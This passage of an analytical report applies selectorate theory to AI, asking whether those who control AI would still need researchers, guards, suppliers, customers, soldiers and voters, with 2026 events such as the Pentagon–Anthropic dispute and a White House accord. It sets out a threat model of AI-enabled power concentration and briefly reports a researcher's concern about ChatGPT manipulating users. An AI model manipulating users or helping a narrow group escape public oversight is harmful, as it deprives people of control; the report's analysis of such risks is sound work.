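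He usually writes about one elite, but he also suggests that citizens may have to rely on rivalry between elite factions, or on a single sympathetic faction. On one view he discusses, elections are just how factions settle whose turn it is to govern. He fears that AI could give a narrow elite the same interests, so that it no longer needed elections for this. But controllers who all wanted to exclude outsiders could still disagree about which of them should lead, and they would still need elections unless they had another way to settle that.

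One of Carvalho's remedies is to choose some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose members of its councils. This would make every resident eligible for a seat, which might enlarge the selectorate. But it would enlarge the winning coalition only if those legislators could block something the leader needed, such as her authority to direct the state's AI systems.

The most recent version, von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), also has a single elite. It reviews why elites extended the vote, and gives less weight to fear of revolt than to governments' need for large armies and educated workers. The historical evidence supports this ranking less than he suggests, because revolutions abroad do seem to have led to reform, while conscription seems to have helped only during wars. Still, he is probably right that automation would weaken all these reasons at once.

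He thinks elites might continue to provide basic services, as the Gulf monarchies do, and that such autocracies could be the most stable of all. He also says autonomous weapons may become widely available to groups other than governments within two decades, which would help outsiders.

One of von Knebel's examples shows a problem with treating the elite as one actor. Industrialists as a group gained from public education, but any one factory owner gained little, and only after decades. A united elite might have paid for schools that its members would never have paid for separately. Unity among AI controllers could therefore occasionally help outsiders, but only while the controllers still wanted something from them.

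In selectorate terms, all four writings predict a smaller winning coalition. But a small coalition can be as divided as a large one, and only Carvalho says much about how such divisions could benefit everyone outside it.

### What it means to need someone

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* makes the idea of needing people more precise by modeling a bargain between humanity and AI. The paper notes that if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it, so we can read the model as one of controllers and outsiders.

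Suppose that the controllers could still produce a share θ of their output if outsiders stopped cooperating. They would then give up at most 1 − θ of their resources to keep that cooperation. Write x for the share of resources that outsiders need to be as well off as they were before AI. An exchange can leave both sides better off only if

x < 1 − θ

(The share that controllers are willing to give must also be enough to keep outsiders able to work.)

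If AI has made resources five times as productive in outsiders' hands, the model's welfare function implies that outsiders need 20 percent of those resources. A deal is then possible if controllers would lose 30 percent of their output without outsiders, but not if they would lose only 10 percent. If the AI systems later become ten times as productive for the controllers, this doesn't change, because what controllers would have with outsiders and what they would have without them grow by the same factor.

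Outsiders' ability to do damage also counts. If they could destroy another 15 percent of output, the controllers would be willing to give them up to 25 percent, which is again more than they need. But the controllers would then be giving up output to prevent damage, and would do better still if the outsiders did not exist, which is dangerous for the outsiders.

Controllers may need a group's work without needing its particular members. Suppose they need technicians and two equally good teams apply. Each team will undercut the other until neither earns more than it would if the controllers turned it away. The loyalty norm rests on the same reasoning. A group has leverage only if it controls something the other side can't get elsewhere, which the paper calls a chokepoint.

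Competition between the buyers has the opposite effect, because two AI owners who need the same team may bid its pay up to the full value of its work. They will not bid more than that, and the value of the work falls to zero once the AI can do the job. Rivalry between controllers can therefore get outsiders a better price only while they have something useful to sell.

In the paper's example, an elite controls computing, and the rest of the population comes to depend on goodwill long before the elite does. People could therefore be better off on average than before AI, even though most of them were worse off.

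The paper recommends that people monitor how much AI depends on them as well as how capable it is. For each group in 2026, this means asking what would stop if its members refused to cooperate and how easily the people who control AI could replace them.

### Staff

AI companies still needed their researchers. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised this work, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but the rapid increase is more worrying for staff than the current share.

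A walkout by researchers would delay a company's next model, but it probably wouldn't stop the models already in use. A company with no rivals could spend a year training new researchers, while a company with a narrow lead might lose that lead. Researchers can also move to a competitor. They therefore have more leverage while AI companies compete, and would lose much of it if the companies merged or agreed not to hire each other's staff.

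Staff tried to use this leverage in early 2026. The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic remove safeguards against using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused, risking a $200 million contract. According to The News International's *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions*, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their leaders to refuse as well. Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire* reported nearly 1,000 signatories, including former employees.

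Clubic compares this with a 2018 protest in which thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google let the contract expire. In 2026 OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon but officially kept restrictions on mass surveillance and the control of weapons. The letter may have helped to preserve those restrictions, or OpenAI's leaders may have wanted them anyway. Staff did not have enough power to prevent the agreement.

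More than 1,100 AI employees signed another open letter in July. Signatures are weak evidence of leverage, because a company can ignore a letter as long as the signers keep working. A leader changing course is better evidence, and *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes such a case using internal Slack messages. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), published the same day, 2 October, reported that elite researchers were leading a revolt at their companies.

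These researchers are presumably among the hardest employees to replace, so their success is weak evidence that other employees would succeed. It does suggest that the head of a leading AI company could not yet ignore them. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also joined public campaigns to influence policy. Schattschneider expected people who are losing a private argument to seek outside support in roughly this way.

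Other employees resigned. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes several departures in February, including Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, and two xAI co-founders who left within 24 hours of each other. Resigning can embarrass a company and deprive it of valuable work, but it also removes someone who might have refused an important order later and lets the company choose a replacement. A researcher who simply leaves may therefore change nothing, unlike a supporter who defects to a challenger.

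#### Security guards

Companies can replace other workers much more easily. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) reports that about 14,000 guards at the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Salesforce authorised a strike on 2 September. They outnumber the employees who signed July's letter by more than twelve to one, but they work for staffing agencies, whose business is recruiting guards.

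Authorising a strike doesn't mean the guards will hold one, and leaving reception desks empty wouldn't shut off an AI system. The guards might still win better pay, since finding thousands of replacements at once would be expensive. They would then be useful to AI companies but wouldn't control AI. A few guards at a data centre, who could let saboteurs in, might have far more power than thousands at offices.

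### Suppliers and customers

AI systems can't run without chips and electricity. The mutualism model suggests that whether the companies that supply them are essential supporters depends on how many suppliers there are. The leaders of a company that makes the only suitable chip can demand a great deal, but a power company can't demand much if nine others can serve the same data centre.

The chip company Nvidia had some of this power. Carvalho describes government-backed supercomputer projects in several countries, including Denmark and Japan, that relied on its hardware. These governments wanted to depend less on American AI companies, but the projects made them depend on Nvidia, which is also American.

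AI companies were also trying to depend less on outside suppliers. When Carvalho wrote in January 2025, Amazon had bought a nuclear-powered data centre for $650 million, Microsoft had agreed to buy electricity from a fusion plant that did not yet exist, and OpenAI wanted to develop its own chip. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown that it could match some leading American models with much less computing power. Even if these efforts succeeded, each company would still need the engineers who ran its power plants and designed its chips, at least until AI could do that work too.

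Customers supply money but don't choose who controls the systems, much like taxpayers outside the selectorate. They can restrain an AI company only if many of them leave together. If a company has ten million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, losing one would barely affect its revenue, but losing half would cost it $100 million a month.

Customers can pay for AI only while they have money. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and that about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. If AI replaced most workers, many people who now pay for AI could no longer afford it. AI companies might then want the government to give people an income so they could keep buying. But a company would gain from this only if others paid most of the cost. If it had to pay $20 in tax for every $20 its customers spent, it would do better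 to sell nothing and keep its computing power for itself.

Advertising creates a similar dependence on the public. A company that sells advertising needs the public's attention, and its advertisers need the public's money, but the company does not need to give the public any say in what its AI systems do. Zoë Hitzig, one of the OpenAI researchers who resigned in February, objected to the company's emerging advertising strategy and to ChatGPT's potential for manipulating users.

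### Soldiers, officials and voters

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what AI would be allowed to do in the armed forces, which still consisted of people. Von Knebel expects drones to reduce governments' need for soldiers but not, in the near term, to replace them completely. Governments also still need police. Carvalho cites research that found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that these purchases helped suppress it. The systems made it easier to find people, but police officers still had to arrest them.

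As armies rely more on AI, some of soldiers' power to refuse orders may pass to the companies that supply it. If an army uses software instead of soldiers to watch protesters, the person able to refuse may be an executive or engineer who has never been in the army. Anthropic's refusal was an early example, but it also showed the limits of this power. The Pentagon could turn to Google and OpenAI, whereas a general whose soldiers all refuse an order may have nobody else to turn to.

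Officials mattered too, since the government used its legal powers to pressure Anthropic. According to Clubic, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused. Such a decision has force only if officials and contractors act on it. For now most of them are people, who might refuse to carry out an order that they or a court considered unlawful.

Voters still chose the president who commanded the Pentagon, so they were part of the selectorate for the most powerful single office with authority over American AI companies, although they had no direct control over any company's systems. People in the industry acted as though votes mattered. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that the political donations of OpenAI's workers aligned with the side of their competitor, Anthropic. Donors would have little reason to give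 if elections did not affect anything they cared about.

Their donations also suggest a weakness in voters' position. Boix reports that the richest 0.01 percent of American households gave between 10 and 15 percent of all campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 percent in 2012. If candidates need a few donors as much as they need millions of votes, the donors may be essential supporters and most voters easily replaceable ones. However, donors cannot put a losing candidate in office as long as officials respect the election result.

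### How the controllers are divided

American AI companies competed for customers, researchers and government contracts. Staff at several of them disagreed openly with their leaders, and those leaders disagreed with each other about politics. Most of these divisions are not between factions in the sense used here, because two companies can compete for customers and still want the same people in government.

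In the dispute over military AI, competition between the companies that control AI strengthened the government. In their letter, staff accused the Pentagon of playing the companies off against each other and argued, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." This fits the mutualism model, in which a buyer who can choose between several suppliers need not give any of them much. Outsiders would have benefited only if the government had then used its position on their behalf.

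The political donations are closer to competition for outsiders' support. If one group of controllers wants regulation and another opposes it, each has a reason to persuade voters. But neither group seems to have offered voters transfers or a lasting say in who commands AI systems.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

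The accord shows that six competitors and a president could agree on a public text when they had to give up little to do so. A pact to exclude outsiders would also need terms for dividing the gains and a way to enforce those terms, and the accord had neither. The accord also does not show that the signatories would remain divided if they could rule without voters, because nobody had offered them that chance.

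The auditors might eventually matter more than the companies' signatures. Audits, like other ways of checking promises, could help the companies keep a pact with each other or help outsiders hold them to their promises, depending on who receives the results.

The accord also left out controllers in other countries. Carvalho expects the United States and China to dominate AI, and a faction losing at home could turn to a foreign power for help instead of to its own public, as Isagoras did in Athens.

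#### Counting the controllers

The number of companies may be a poor guide to the number of rival controllers, because one person can control many companies through others. In Carvalho's example, an investor buys 51 percent of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51 percent of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51 percent of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The investor effectively controls 111 companies worth a total of $300 billion, although she is entitled to only about 30 percent of their profits.

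A customer might see these as 111 competitors, but a leader looking for essential supporters would count them as one person. Counting each company as one supporter could also make the total too low, since a single company may contain several people who could each shut its systems down. To estimate W, researchers would need to know who owned the companies and who could change access to their systems.

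### Signs of a shrinking winning coalition

By early October 2026, no country had reached the situation this report assumes. AI companies still needed researchers, suppliers and customers, and governments still needed soldiers, officials and, in democracies, voters. The table lists signs that would suggest each group was becoming unnecessary, and changes that could easily be mistaken for such signs.

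| Group | Sign that controllers no longer need it | What might look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A company carries out a major project without delay after the responsible staff refuse | Layoffs among people who could never have stopped it |
| Suppliers | AI systems produce and maintain their own chips and power supply | A company switches from one supplier to another |
| Customers and taxpayers | Revenue from AI holds up when household incomes fall | More sales to businesses that sell to households |
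| Soldiers and officials | A government enforces an order that most of them refuse to carry out | Purchases of drones that still need human crews |
| Voters | The winners of an election cannot take command of the state's AI systems | Low turnout or a one-sided result |

The most direct sign that staff are becoming less essential would be a fall in the number of people who must consent before someone can redirect the AI systems or lock others out. The share of research that AI leads is only an indirect measure. If Claude led 90 percent of Anthropic's research but any one of 20 engineers could still halt it, those engineers would be as essential as before. If Claude led only 30 percent but the chief executive could change every access permission alone, the engineers would already have lost much of their power.

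Outsiders might not notice this, because a company could change its permissions without telling anyone. A long period without refusals would be hard to interpret, because staff might agree with their leaders, be afraid, or know that refusing would make no difference.

Revenue is easier to observe, but the immediate buyer may not be the one who ultimately pays. An AI company that sells only to supermarkets still depends on shoppers. The same is true of governments. Suppose a government gets half its revenue from taxes on wages and half from taxes on AI companies. If wages fall by 40 percent, it appears to lose only 20 percent of its revenue. But if the AI companies sell mainly to wage earners, the government will lose more because their profits will fall too. Its revenue would stop depending on the public only if AI revenue came from something that did not depend on household spending, such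 as exports or goods that AI systems produced for the controllers themselves.

The clearest test is an election that the governing party loses. The new government should be able to direct the state's AI systems, remove its predecessors' access and order an inspection of what the systems have been doing. If the old leaders or their suppliers could prevent this, the election would not have transferred power to the new government. Between elections, inspectors could check whether command of the systems belongs to an office or to particular people, and whether anyone outside the government can cancel a new leader's access.
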